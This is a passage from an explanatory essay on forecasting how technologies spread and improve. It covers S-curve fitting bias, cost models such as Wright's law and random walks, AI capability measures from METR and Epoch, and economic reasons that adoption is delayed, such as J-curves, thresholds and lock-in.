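Forecasters often use non-linear least squares instead, which fits the curve directly to the raw adoption figures and assumes errors of the same absolute size at every stage. On the same simulated data, the median estimate was closer to the true ceiling, at about 0.7 of it, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. A few enormous values make the average forecast far too high, while the typical forecast is still too low.

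Wagenvoort sees the downward bias as a statistical basis for Amara's law. This saying, named after the American forecaster Roy Amara, is that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The simulations support the second half, because someone who fits a curve early will usually predict too low a ceiling. They offer much less support for the first half. Overestimates in the short run would require an estimated growth rate that is clearly too high, but the median estimate in Wagenvoort's main simulations was within 1 percent of the true rate.

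It is also unclear how far Amara's law is true. Fye and colleagues found that forecast events came early about as often as they came late, and few of the forecasters in the scoring studies were fitting S-curves. Amara's law is also about the effects of technology, whereas the simulations are about its adoption. The bias is a good explanation of why fitted curves have so often been too low, as in many renewable energy projections, but it probably explains only a small part of how people in general misjudge technology.

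### A correction and its assumptions

If the bias is predictable, a forecaster can try to remove it. Wagenvoort's correction begins with an ordinary fit, which estimates the growth rate and noise well but the ceiling poorly. The forecaster then chooses a ceiling and simulates many adoption histories with that ceiling and the estimated growth rate and noise. Each history is cut off at different stages and fitted, to measure how far the estimated ceiling falls below the chosen one on average.

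The method matches the real data to a stage in the simulated histories by comparing how far ahead the estimated inflection point lies. If the first fit to the real data gave a ceiling of 8 percent, and fits to the simulated histories at the matching stage gave 0.4 of their true ceiling, the corrected estimate is 8 divided by 0.4, or 20 percent.

In simulations at 5 percent diffusion, the median corrected estimate was close to the true ceiling, and half of the estimates were between 0.6 and 1.25 times its value. The corrected estimates varied more than the uncorrected ones, so the correction reduces consistent error but increases random error.

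Wagenvoort is open about what it requires:

- The first estimates of growth and noise must be nearly unbiased. When he doubled the noise, the median corrected ceiling was still only 30 to 80 percent of the true one in the earliest stages.
- The size of the disturbances must be proportional to the level of adoption in the early years. If it is fixed, the bias depends on the true ceiling, which is the very thing the forecaster wants to find.
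- Adoption must follow the assumed S-curve throughout, without a break such as a new subsidy or a ban.

Real data may not meet these conditions. He applied the correction to electric cars, which made up about 20 percent of new car sales in 2024, and got a share of about 70 percent by 2030. But he had only 15 yearly observations, and the noise was about four times as high as in his main simulations. In a simulated test with 20 observations and slightly more noise than in the car data, the uncorrected ceilings were too high rather than too low. He presents the 70 percent figure as an illustration of the method, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast.

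The last condition is the most serious because the correction removes the error caused by too little data only when the forecaster knows the form of the damping. It does not address Sandberg and colleagues' deeper objection, which applies when that form is unknown.

### What 120 mature technologies have in common

Whether real technologies slow down in similar ways is something only history can settle, and another chapter of the thesis, written with three co-authors, provides the best evidence so far. Wagenvoort and his colleagues collected 1,362 series of historical data and reduced them to 120 distinct technologies, from canals to mobile phones, that had reached at least 80 percent of their estimated ceilings. They then compared several S-curves and settled on the Bertalanffy–Richards curve:

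$$y' = k\left[1-\left(\frac{y}{L}\right)^{\beta}\right]y$$

The extra number $\beta$ controls the shape of the curve. When $\beta$ equals 1, this is the logistic curve, which is symmetrical. A value of about 2/3 fitted the data better, which moves the inflection point from 50 percent of the ceiling to about 46 percent and makes the final approach slower than the start. This matters for early forecasts because, at 5 percent of the ceiling, damping has reduced the growth rate by nearly 14 percent on this curve, compared with 5 percent on a logistic curve. If technologies follow this curve, early data contain more information about the ceiling than the logistic equation implies.

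After the researchers rescaled every technology to the same ceiling, growth rate and date, a single curve explained 93 percent of the variance. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each technology had its own fitted ceiling, growth rate and date, and any curves that rise from near 0 to near 1 look somewhat alike. An earlier version of the study, announced as a Santa Fe Institute talk, covered 47 technologies and used the Gompertz curve, whose inflection point is at 37 percent of the ceiling. In the larger study, the Gompertz curve gave forecasts that were strongly biased downwards. It therefore seems wise to treat S-curves as empirical regularities rather than as causal mechanisms or universal laws, as Tankwa (2026) argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*.

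Forecasting is a harder test than fitting a curve in hindsight. The team ran backtests, which test a method on past data using only what was known at the time. Their method starts from the range of growth rates and noise levels across the whole collection and adjusts it to the technology's early data. For forecasts made when a technology was at 5 percent of its eventual level, the median error was less than a factor of two, even decades ahead. If such a forecast gives 40 percent adoption, the truth is typically between 20 and 80 percent. That is good accuracy for so early a forecast, but 20 and 80 percent are the two ceilings in the table above, so very different outcomes are still possible. Because the error is a median, about half the forecasts at a given distance did worse.

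The backtest was not fully out-of-sample, because the team chose $\beta$ and the starting ranges after looking at all 120 histories in full. They argue that this makes little difference because they did not tune these values to any single technology. Only 68 of the 120 histories had enough early data for a forecast at 5 percent.

A bigger limitation is that the collection consists of technologies that succeeded. The researchers could use only records that somebody had kept, and they acknowledge an inevitable bias towards successful technologies. Langrené and colleagues mention the Dvorak keyboard, which was designed in 1932 to improve on the usual layout but has never spread widely. Suppose 100 inventions each gain a small following, then 40 spread and 60 stall. If records survive mainly for the 40, a method tested on those records can be accurate to within a factor of two and still be far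 too optimistic about a typical new invention. The tested accuracy applies to technologies that will follow a full S-curve, and an observer in the early years can't be sure which ones those are.

The team also needed hindsight to place a technology "at 5 percent", because they calculated each technology's stage from its eventual level in order to compare like with like. While a technology is still spreading, nobody knows whether it is at 5 percent of its ceiling or 50 percent.

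### Solar power in 2050

Solar power supplied 1.9 of the 31 petawatt-hours of electricity the world generated in 2024 (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours). According to the thesis, this is between 0.3 and 14 percent of solar's eventual level. Solar's growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential, so the data hardly constrain the point at which it will slow.

The forecast for solar generation in 2050 has a median of about 80 petawatt-hours a year and a 90 percent interval from 13 to 470. That range runs from less than half of the electricity the world generated in 2024 to fifteen times all of it. The median is roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, but on its own it would have been a much worse forecast because it leaves out this uncertainty. Backtests had shown that the method was somewhat overconfident about high outcomes, so the team widened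 the intervals to match the errors in those tests.

Wind power's growth seems to have begun to slow, and the same method gives it a 90 percent interval of 4 to 17 petawatt-hours in 2050. The top of the interval is about four times the bottom, compared with 36 times for solar. Wind's interval is narrower largely because more of its slowdown is already visible in the data.

Even the interval for solar has some practical use. The team compared it with 1,837 scenarios from the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In these scenarios, solar typically supplies 7.7 petawatt-hours in 2050, which is below the bottom of the interval. The scenarios explore what policy could achieve and are not strictly forecasts, but anyone who plans around the typical one is relying on an outcome that has less than a 5 percent chance under this method.

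The limits of the interval are also uncertain. A later version of the chapter, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), gives an interval of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, with a median of about 85. The median barely changed between versions, but the upper limit fell by more than a third.

The method uses only the history of solar output and ignores cost, competition and demand, so outside knowledge can narrow the range further. World energy use has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since about 1960. If useful energy grows at that rate, it will reach about 130 petawatt-hours by 2050, and a solar output of 470 would be more than three times that amount. A forecaster who expects demand to keep growing at that rate has good reason to lower the top of the range. Countries that adopted early also provide evidence. *Rethinking S-curves for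 policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) reports that peak growth in the leading countries gives a reliable upper bound on expansion worldwide, and that measures of a technology's current growth phase did better in backtests than the parameters of a fitted S-curve. The entry of Griliches's seed producers into the adjacent district had been a similar guide. A bound of this kind limits how fast a technology can spread but does not show where adoption will stop.

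## How far trends in performance and cost can be extrapolated

A technology can keep getting better and cheaper after its adoption starts to level off. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, compared the spread of 18 products in the United States, including washing machines and personal computers, with progress in the technologies behind them. Performance kept improving without slowing, even in the later stages of adoption, when the products spread more slowly. Adoption slows because a market runs out of new buyers, and that limit does not apply to performance or cost. Forecasters therefore often assume that past improvement will continue at the same rate, and several research teams have measured the resulting errors.

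### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially. It doubled every year at first and later every two years, according to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*. Researchers now use the name "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

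$$c_t = c_0e^{\mu t}$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of one unit in year $t$, and $\mu$ is the rate of change, which is negative when the cost is falling. If $\mu$ is −0.10, the cost falls by just under 10 percent a year and halves in about seven years.

Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, had proposed a different rule in 1936. In Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have made so far, $Z$, and not on the date:

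$$c = aZ^{-b}$$

Economists call this relationship an experience curve. The constant $a$ is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of $Z$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated $b$ at 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling cuts the cost by 23 percent.

The laws suggest different policies. Under Moore's law a government that wants cheap solar power can simply wait, whereas under Wright's law somebody has to build the modules. It is hard to tell from the data which law is right, because cumulative production usually grows at a fairly steady rate $r$. In that case Wright's law becomes

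$$c_t = c_0e^{-brt}$$

Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power $-b$. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production also grows exponentially at rate $r$, cost falls exponentially over time, as in Moore's law, and log cost changes by $\mu = -br$ a year. For solar modules, $b$ was 0.38 and $r$ was about 0.318 a year, which gives a fall in log cost of 0.121 a year and matches the measured fall.

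In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas for forecasting technology costs on the past costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining both laws fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the team dropped it from the comparison.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If solar production grew at half its past rate, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by about 6 percent a year instead of 11, while Moore's law would still predict 11. However, lower prices also increase sales, so some of the correlation between production and cost may exist because falling costs raise production. Lafond and his co-authors consider the correlation well established, but not the claim that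 production causes the fall in cost.

### A random walk with drift

Neither formula gives the likely size of a forecasting error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by adding chance to Moore's law. Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of the cost. Then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the log cost changes by the drift $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$ with mean zero and standard deviation $K$. This is a random walk with drift. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher cost.

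A forecast from an ordinary trend line assumes that the same shortage is temporary and that costs will return to the line. Nagy and colleagues used trend lines, so their forecast cost of solar electricity dropped sharply in the first year, because recent costs had been above the line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they start from the latest cost and extend the average of the last $m$ yearly changes, which they write as $\hat\mu$. (This $m$ has nothing to do with the market size in the Bass model.)

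$$\hat y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat\mu\tau$$

The forecast error is then

$$\tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

The sum contains the shocks of the next $\tau$ years. Each has variance $K^2$, so together they contribute $\tau K^2$. The other term comes from using a slightly wrong drift. An average of $m$ changes has variance $K^2/m$, and the mistake recurs in each of the $\tau$ years, which makes its variance $\tau^2K^2/m$. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add up:

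$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The table gives the value of the bracket for a short and a long record.

| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 past changes | 1.2 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 33 past changes | 1.0 | 5.8 | 13.0 | 32.1 |

More data help most with long forecasts, because error in the estimated drift contributes more than future shocks once the forecast horizon is longer than the record. Even an endless record would not remove the first term, $\tau$, which comes from those shocks. The forecaster must also estimate $K$, and this multiplies the expected squared error, as a ratio to the estimated $K^2$, by $(m-1)/(m-3)$. That factor doubles the ratio with five past changes but adds only 7 percent with 33.

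Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a $K$ of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. The expected change in log cost over the ten years to 2023 is −1.0, so the median forecast is $0.82 × e^{-1}$, or about 30 cents. The error variance is 0.15² × 13.0, or 0.29, which gives a standard deviation of 0.54. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side, which is equivalent to dividing and multiplying the median by about 2.9, so it runs from 10 to 87 cents. The upper end is above the 2013 price, so the forecast includes a small chance that the price will not fall.

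### How the models did on past data

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They then made 6,391 backtest forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

Farmer and Lafond corrected this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, so that bad years tend to follow bad years. This widens the solar interval to between 7 cents and $1.26. With the same correction, they estimated about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

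The corrected model fits the errors well, but the explanation for them is less certain. The model's carry-over of 63 percent was chosen because it matched the errors. Direct estimates from the cost records averaged only 25 percent, which is inconsistent with the distribution of errors. With such short records, it is hard to tell which figure is more accurate.

The choice of technologies also favoured the method, as it did in the adoption backtests by Wagenvoort and colleagues. Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which 13 technologies to drop, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. Even among the 53 they kept, costs fell slightly less than predicted at horizons beyond eleven years, though few records were long enough to test this.

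They also found that technologies that improve faster tend to be less predictable, which is a reason for caution in forecasting AI. The measure they used for milk production improved by 2 percent a year, with yearly shocks of about the same size. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year, but a typical shock could more than double it or cut it by more than half.

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on experience curves, using 51 of the technologies. Although they used the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster has, forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law. Cumulative production grew so smoothly that knowing it added little to knowing the date. Their data came from published studies of experience curves, which probably over-represent technologies whose costs follow such a curve.

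These models have also done better than experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared them with structured surveys of experts on the 2019 costs of six energy technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell (listed in CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*). The models' 90 percent ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did.

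But the models were also too pessimistic, and the median forecasts were higher than the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, most of the errors share one cause. Meng and colleagues gave a similar caution in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

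Experts may be more useful for judging a technology's design than for forecasting its cost directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts judge how complex a design is and how much it must be customised, and the experience curves of similar technologies are then used to project its cost. In a retrospective check on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

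### METR's time horizon

AI has no agreed unit comparable to dollars per watt, and its records are short. The best-known attempt at a unit comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

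The same publication gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. The table projects each one two years ahead from a horizon of 320 minutes, counting 40 hours as a working week.

| Trend since | Doubling time (days) | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 13 times | 1.8 weeks |
| 2023 | 131 | 48 times | 6 weeks |
| 2024 | 89 | 295 times | 39 weeks |

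Another estimate of the doubling time over the long period, 207 days, gives 12-fold growth. The results differ so much because growth over two years is $2^{730/d}$, where $d$ is the doubling time in days. Shortening $d$ from 207 to 89 days raises the number of doublings from 3.5 to 8.2, which makes the final horizon about 25 times as long.

Reasonable arguments support both the long and the short period. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used more past data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail, which favours starting in 2019. That argument holds only if the underlying rate has stayed the same. If AI progress really sped up around 2024, including older models makes the estimate too low. But a fast spell can also be luck, and someone who picks the starting date after seeing the data can easily mistake it for a new trend.

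Forecasters of rocket launch costs have the same difficulty. *From Sputnik to Starship* bases its central forecast on growth since 2010, because a statistical test suggested that growth accelerated at about that time. In this forecast, the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit falls from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. The study also makes forecasts based on growth over the past 10 and 30 years. AI forecasters should also show results for several periods, since the choice of period is a large part of the uncertainty.

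Later evidence favours the values in the middle of the table. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time of METR's 80 percent horizon at 4.2 months, which implies about 52-fold growth in two years. The 80 percent horizon uses a stricter success rate, so the two trends need not match exactly.

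Checking these forecasts has become difficult because the tasks are almost too short to measure the latest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks around that length and beyond, and it has few that long. If there were ten, a model with an even chance on each could easily complete anywhere from two to eight, and each success or failure would change the estimated horizon a great deal.

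METR reported the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview only as at least 16 hours because the measurement had reached its limit. Plotting this as exactly 16 hours would make progress appear to slow when it may not have. Nobody can yet use METR's tasks to tell a horizon of two weeks from one of 39 weeks.

### Benchmark ceilings and Epoch's index

Most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) have an even firmer limit, because no model can score above 100 percent. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent fourteen months later, when GPT-6 Astra took the test (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish the best models.

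The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, so the early score is out of 50 problems and the later one out of 43. The rise is far too large to be a result of this change.

Scores that levelled off at 100 percent would show only that the model had solved every problem on the test. A model that can barely solve all 43 gets the same score as one that can also solve much harder problems. Scores can even follow a full S-curve while ability rises at a constant rate. Suppose each year's progress multiplies a model's odds of solving a typical problem by 7.4. Starting from 2 percent, its scores in successive years would be about 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. The yearly gain falls from 38 points to 10, even though the model improved as much in the last year as in any other. An S-curve fitted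 to these scores would correctly identify the test's maximum score, but it would not show a limit to mathematical ability.

Epoch's Capabilities Index gets around this limit by combining many benchmarks. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so harder tests can still distinguish models that score near the maximum on easier ones. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, so progress seems to have sped up once and then held steady.

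This makes it more likely that the faster growth in METR's figures since 2024 is real. It is not independent confirmation, because both organisations test many of the same models, and developers may have improved those models most on the kinds of task found in benchmarks.

Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential depends on the measure. The index rises in a roughly straight line, while METR's horizon rises exponentially, and both can be accurate accounts of the same progress. At 15 points a year, the index would reach about 197 in September 2028, but nobody can say what a model with that score would be able to do. A horizon in weeks of work is easier to interpret, though harder to measure.

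### What the trend leaves out

A smooth trend can hide changes of method. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the decades of exponential growth in computing as a series of overlapping S-curves, each from a different innovation. As one method approached its limit, another took over. The overall curve shows that replacements arrived in time in the past, but not whether the next one is ready. Progress in AI could likewise slow if current training methods reach a limit, or speed up if researchers find better ones.

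A trend plotted against the date can also hide a dependence on resources. AI developers have used rapidly growing amounts of computing power and money, and extrapolating the trend assumes that this growth will continue. If AI progress behaves like cost under Wright's law, halving the growth of those resources would halve the rate of progress, just as halving the growth of production would halve the rate at which solar modules get cheaper. It is uncertain whether AI progress does follow this pattern, and it isn't obvious whether computing power, research effort or use by customers should count as experience for AI. *The structure of technological learning* shows how much such choices can matter. In its projections of the cost of electrolysis plants, equally defensible versions of the experience curve gave materially different results even with the same learning rate.

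Practical value is even harder to infer from these trends. A model that succeeds half the time may save a programmer hours if she can check its work in minutes, but it could be useless to an accountant who has to redo the whole task to find the mistakes. How much a firm gains from a longer time horizon also depends on what else it has to change before it can use the model, and neither METR nor Epoch's index measures this.

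## Why adoption depends on more than the technology

A firm can have good reasons not to buy a technology that already works. It may not have found a use for the technology, or it may lack the complements that make it worth using, such as skills, data, redesigned work or legal approval. It may also expect a cheaper version next year, or want to see what competitors do first. These reasons don't appear in trends in performance and cost, and some are much easier to foresee than others.

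### What Popper's argument leaves predictable

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that part of the future is unpredictable in principle because it depends on discoveries not yet made. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it.

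Popper thought some social prediction was still possible, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under given conditions. A forecaster in 1900 could not have described the transistor, but the electric motor already existed, and its spread through factories depended largely on costs and buildings that anyone could study. Cost trends are also still partly predictable. Farmer and Lafond's model gives a likely price for solar modules ten years ahead without describing the improvements that will lower it, although it assumes that people will keep finding them.

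New uses are harder to forecast. The maximum level of adoption depends partly on uses that nobody has discovered yet, so a forecast of it can fail even when forecasters fully understand the technology.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

Rosenberg, who liked to tell the Western Union story, collected many such failures. Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says* reports a 1994 talk in which he said the future was "obviously not obvious" to contemporaries of most major twentieth-century inventions. Guglielmo Marconi, for example, did not foresee broadcasting. He expected people to use radio mainly where wires could not reach, such as between ships and the shore.

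The Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty* gives two of Rosenberg's reasons why the spread of new technology is hard to forecast. New technologies usually start out primitive, and their success may depend on other inventions. The laser illustrates both. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first saw no point in patenting it, because light had never been important to communications. By the early 1990s, new fibre-optic cables, which transmit laser light, could carry nearly 1.5 million conversations, compared with 138 for the best transatlantic cable of 1966.

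The lawyers' mistake is understandable, because to see the laser's value in 1960 they would have had to foresee a second invention in a different field. A laser was of little use to a telephone company without glass fibre clear enough to carry light over useful distances, and engineers at Corning first made such fibre in 1970.

An estimate of a technology's maximum adoption based on known uses will be too low if important new uses turn up. But Rosenberg selected his cases, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. Some expected uses also never arrive, such as nuclear mining, which Kahn and Wiener forecast.

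### Factories built around a shaft

Engineers foresaw the main uses of electricity, but its adoption was delayed, largely because it required other changes too. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory linked a whole production line to one large engine. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and its drive belts all ran at the same speed.

Many factory owners began by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. This could save energy, but it left the work organised as before. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A firm could then put up a cheaper single-storey building, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others.

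David argued that owners were slow to make this change largely because their old factories were still serviceable. Fast-growing industries moved first, since they were building new plants anyway. If factories last forty years and owners adopt the new layout only when they rebuild, the layout will take twenty years to reach half of them, even if every owner knows from the start that it is better. A forecaster could have estimated the delay from the age of the buildings, without predicting any new invention.

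Homes also depended on a complement, the supply network. Even in urban areas, only 8 percent of homes had electric lighting in 1899, according to David. He estimates that factories were half electrified by about 1919, but the date depends on what one counts. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, cites a series by Goldin and Katz in which electricity rises from 9 percent of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 to 53 percent in 1929. The estimates probably differ because Goldin and Katz counted only electricity that factories bought, and many factories generated their own.

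Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major branches of American manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the 1910s. Such a broad acceleration suggests a common cause more than separate inventions, although the change in the labour market also affected many branches.

David (1989) warned that the analogy between electricity and computing would have many limitations if people took it very literally. One obvious limitation is that a firm can install software without waiting for its building to wear out. We can therefore learn little about AI from the forty-year lifetime of a factory, even if firms have to reorganise their work in both cases.

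### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation costs money before it earns any. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on training, new processes and other intangible assets. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, shows how this spending can distort official statistics. Statisticians count the labour that goes into these assets but miss much of their value, so measured productivity is too low at first. Later, when the assets help to produce ordinary goods, it grows too fast.

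A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the work, and measured output falls from 100 to 90. If we value the new design at the ten units those workers would otherwise have made, true output is still 100. The next year all 100 work in production, and the better design lets them make 115 units. Measured output per worker has grown by 28 percent, but true output per worker by only 15 percent. On a graph, measured output dips and then rises steeply, roughly in the shape of a J.

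Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied their method to computer hardware and software in the United States. They estimated that by the end of 2017 the level of total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. The estimate depends on how they valued assets that nobody observes directly, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size.

The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for AI's weak effect on productivity so far, but it is easy to misuse. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, applies it to AI and cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which about 90 percent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. We would expect that result at the bottom of a J-curve, but also if AI were not very useful to those firms. To tell which is true, a forecaster needs evidence that firms are making the investments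 the J-curve assumes, such as time spent on training or redesigning jobs.

### Waiting for a better version

In 1976 Rosenberg pointed out that a buyer's decision depends on expected improvements as well as on the technology now for sale. Rapid progress can therefore delay adoption, because someone who buys today gives up the chance to buy a better or cheaper version later.

Suppose three firms are considering a machine that costs $100,000 today, and all expect its price to fall by 40 percent a year. Each firm could use one machine for the next six years, after which the machine will be worthless. The firms differ in how much the machine would save them each year. The table shows each firm's total savings minus the price, in thousands of dollars and ignoring interest, with the best choice in bold.

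| Saving per year | Buy now (price 100) | In 1 year (60) | In 2 years (36) | In 3 years (22) | In 4 years (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **200** | 190 | 164 | 128 | 87 |
| 30 | 80 | **90** | 84 | 68 | 47 |
| 10 | −40 | −10 | 4 | **8** | 7 |

The second firm would make a profit of $80,000 by buying now, but it waits, because a year's delay cuts the price by $40,000 and loses it only $30,000 in savings. If it expected the price to fall by only 20 percent a year, it would buy at once. In this example, a firm should wait as long as it expects the price to fall by more than a year's savings over the next year.

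The three firms buy at different times even though they have the same information and don't imitate each other. Differing needs and a falling price can therefore produce gradual adoption on their own. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss, 1994) models firms that expect the best current technology to improve, and finds empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

A firm has less reason to wait when it can rent the technology. If it pays for an AI model by the month, it can switch when a better one appears, so it loses little by starting now. It risks losing more on whatever it builds around the model. For example, it might spend a year on software that catches a model's typical mistakes, and the next model might no longer make them. Early users also gain experience that they could not get by waiting, which the table leaves out.

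### Thresholds

Some buyers wait until others have bought. The imitation term in the Bass model averages this effect across the population, but the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that such averages can be very misleading. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but he also meant the model to apply to the spread of innovations.

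A person's threshold is the number of others who must adopt a technology before that person will. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them eventually adopt. The person with threshold 0 adopts first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and those two are enough for the next, until everyone has adopted. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, adoption would stop after the first person, because nobody would be willing to be second.

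The average threshold is 49.5 in the first group and 49.51 in the second. A survey of people's willingness to adopt would find no difference between them, but a forecaster who saw only how many people adopted would probably conclude that the first group was far more enthusiastic. A seller could also easily reverse the failure in the second group by giving one free copy to any non-user. The group would then have two users, which is enough for the two people whose threshold is 2 to adopt, and everyone else would follow.

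The sudden change does not depend on such an artificially exact chain of thresholds. Granovetter also drew thresholds from a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of adopters rose slowly to about 6, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed about 12.2. No real survey could measure thresholds precisely enough to show whether a population was above or below that point.

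People and organizations also respond more to some adopters than to others. A hospital may ignore a technology that a hundred retailers use but adopt it after one respected hospital does, so the number of adopters can be a poor measure of the pressure on others to adopt.

### Lock-in

Imitation can also decide which of several rival versions of a technology wins. The economist Brian Arthur modelled this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He assumed that each version becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because suppliers make more compatible products and more workers learn to use it.

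Suppose half of all buyers prefer system A and half prefer system B. Getting the preferred system is worth 5 points to a buyer, and every earlier purchase of a system adds 1 point to its value. Buyers arrive in random order and at first choose the system they prefer. But once A is six purchases ahead, even buyers who prefer B do better with A, so everybody chooses A from then on. On average, it takes 36 purchases for one of the systems to get this far ahead.

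A forecaster who knew all of this could confidently predict that one system would take the whole market, but would have no better than an even chance of naming it. Total adoption of the technology can therefore be much more predictable than the success of a particular version. The winner becomes easy to predict after the lead reaches six, but by then the early purchases have already determined it.

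People disagree about how often this leaves the world with an inferior technology. The usual example is the standard typewriter keyboard, which supposedly survived only because typists had already learned it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was weak and came partly from Dvorak's own work. Their criticism weakens the keyboard example more than it weakens Arthur's point about prediction, which holds even if the two competing technologies are equally good.

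### The Music Lab experiment

Nobody can rerun history to check whether a successful product would succeed again. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts addressed this problem with an artificial music market, and published the results in *Science* in 2006. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands to 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download those they liked.

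The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of songs and bands. The other eight were separate "worlds", whose members also saw how often earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so any difference between worlds had to come from chance and the way people responded to each other.

In the worlds where listeners could see download counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the winners differed from world to world. Both effects grew stronger in a second version of the experiment, where the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them randomly. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among the independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

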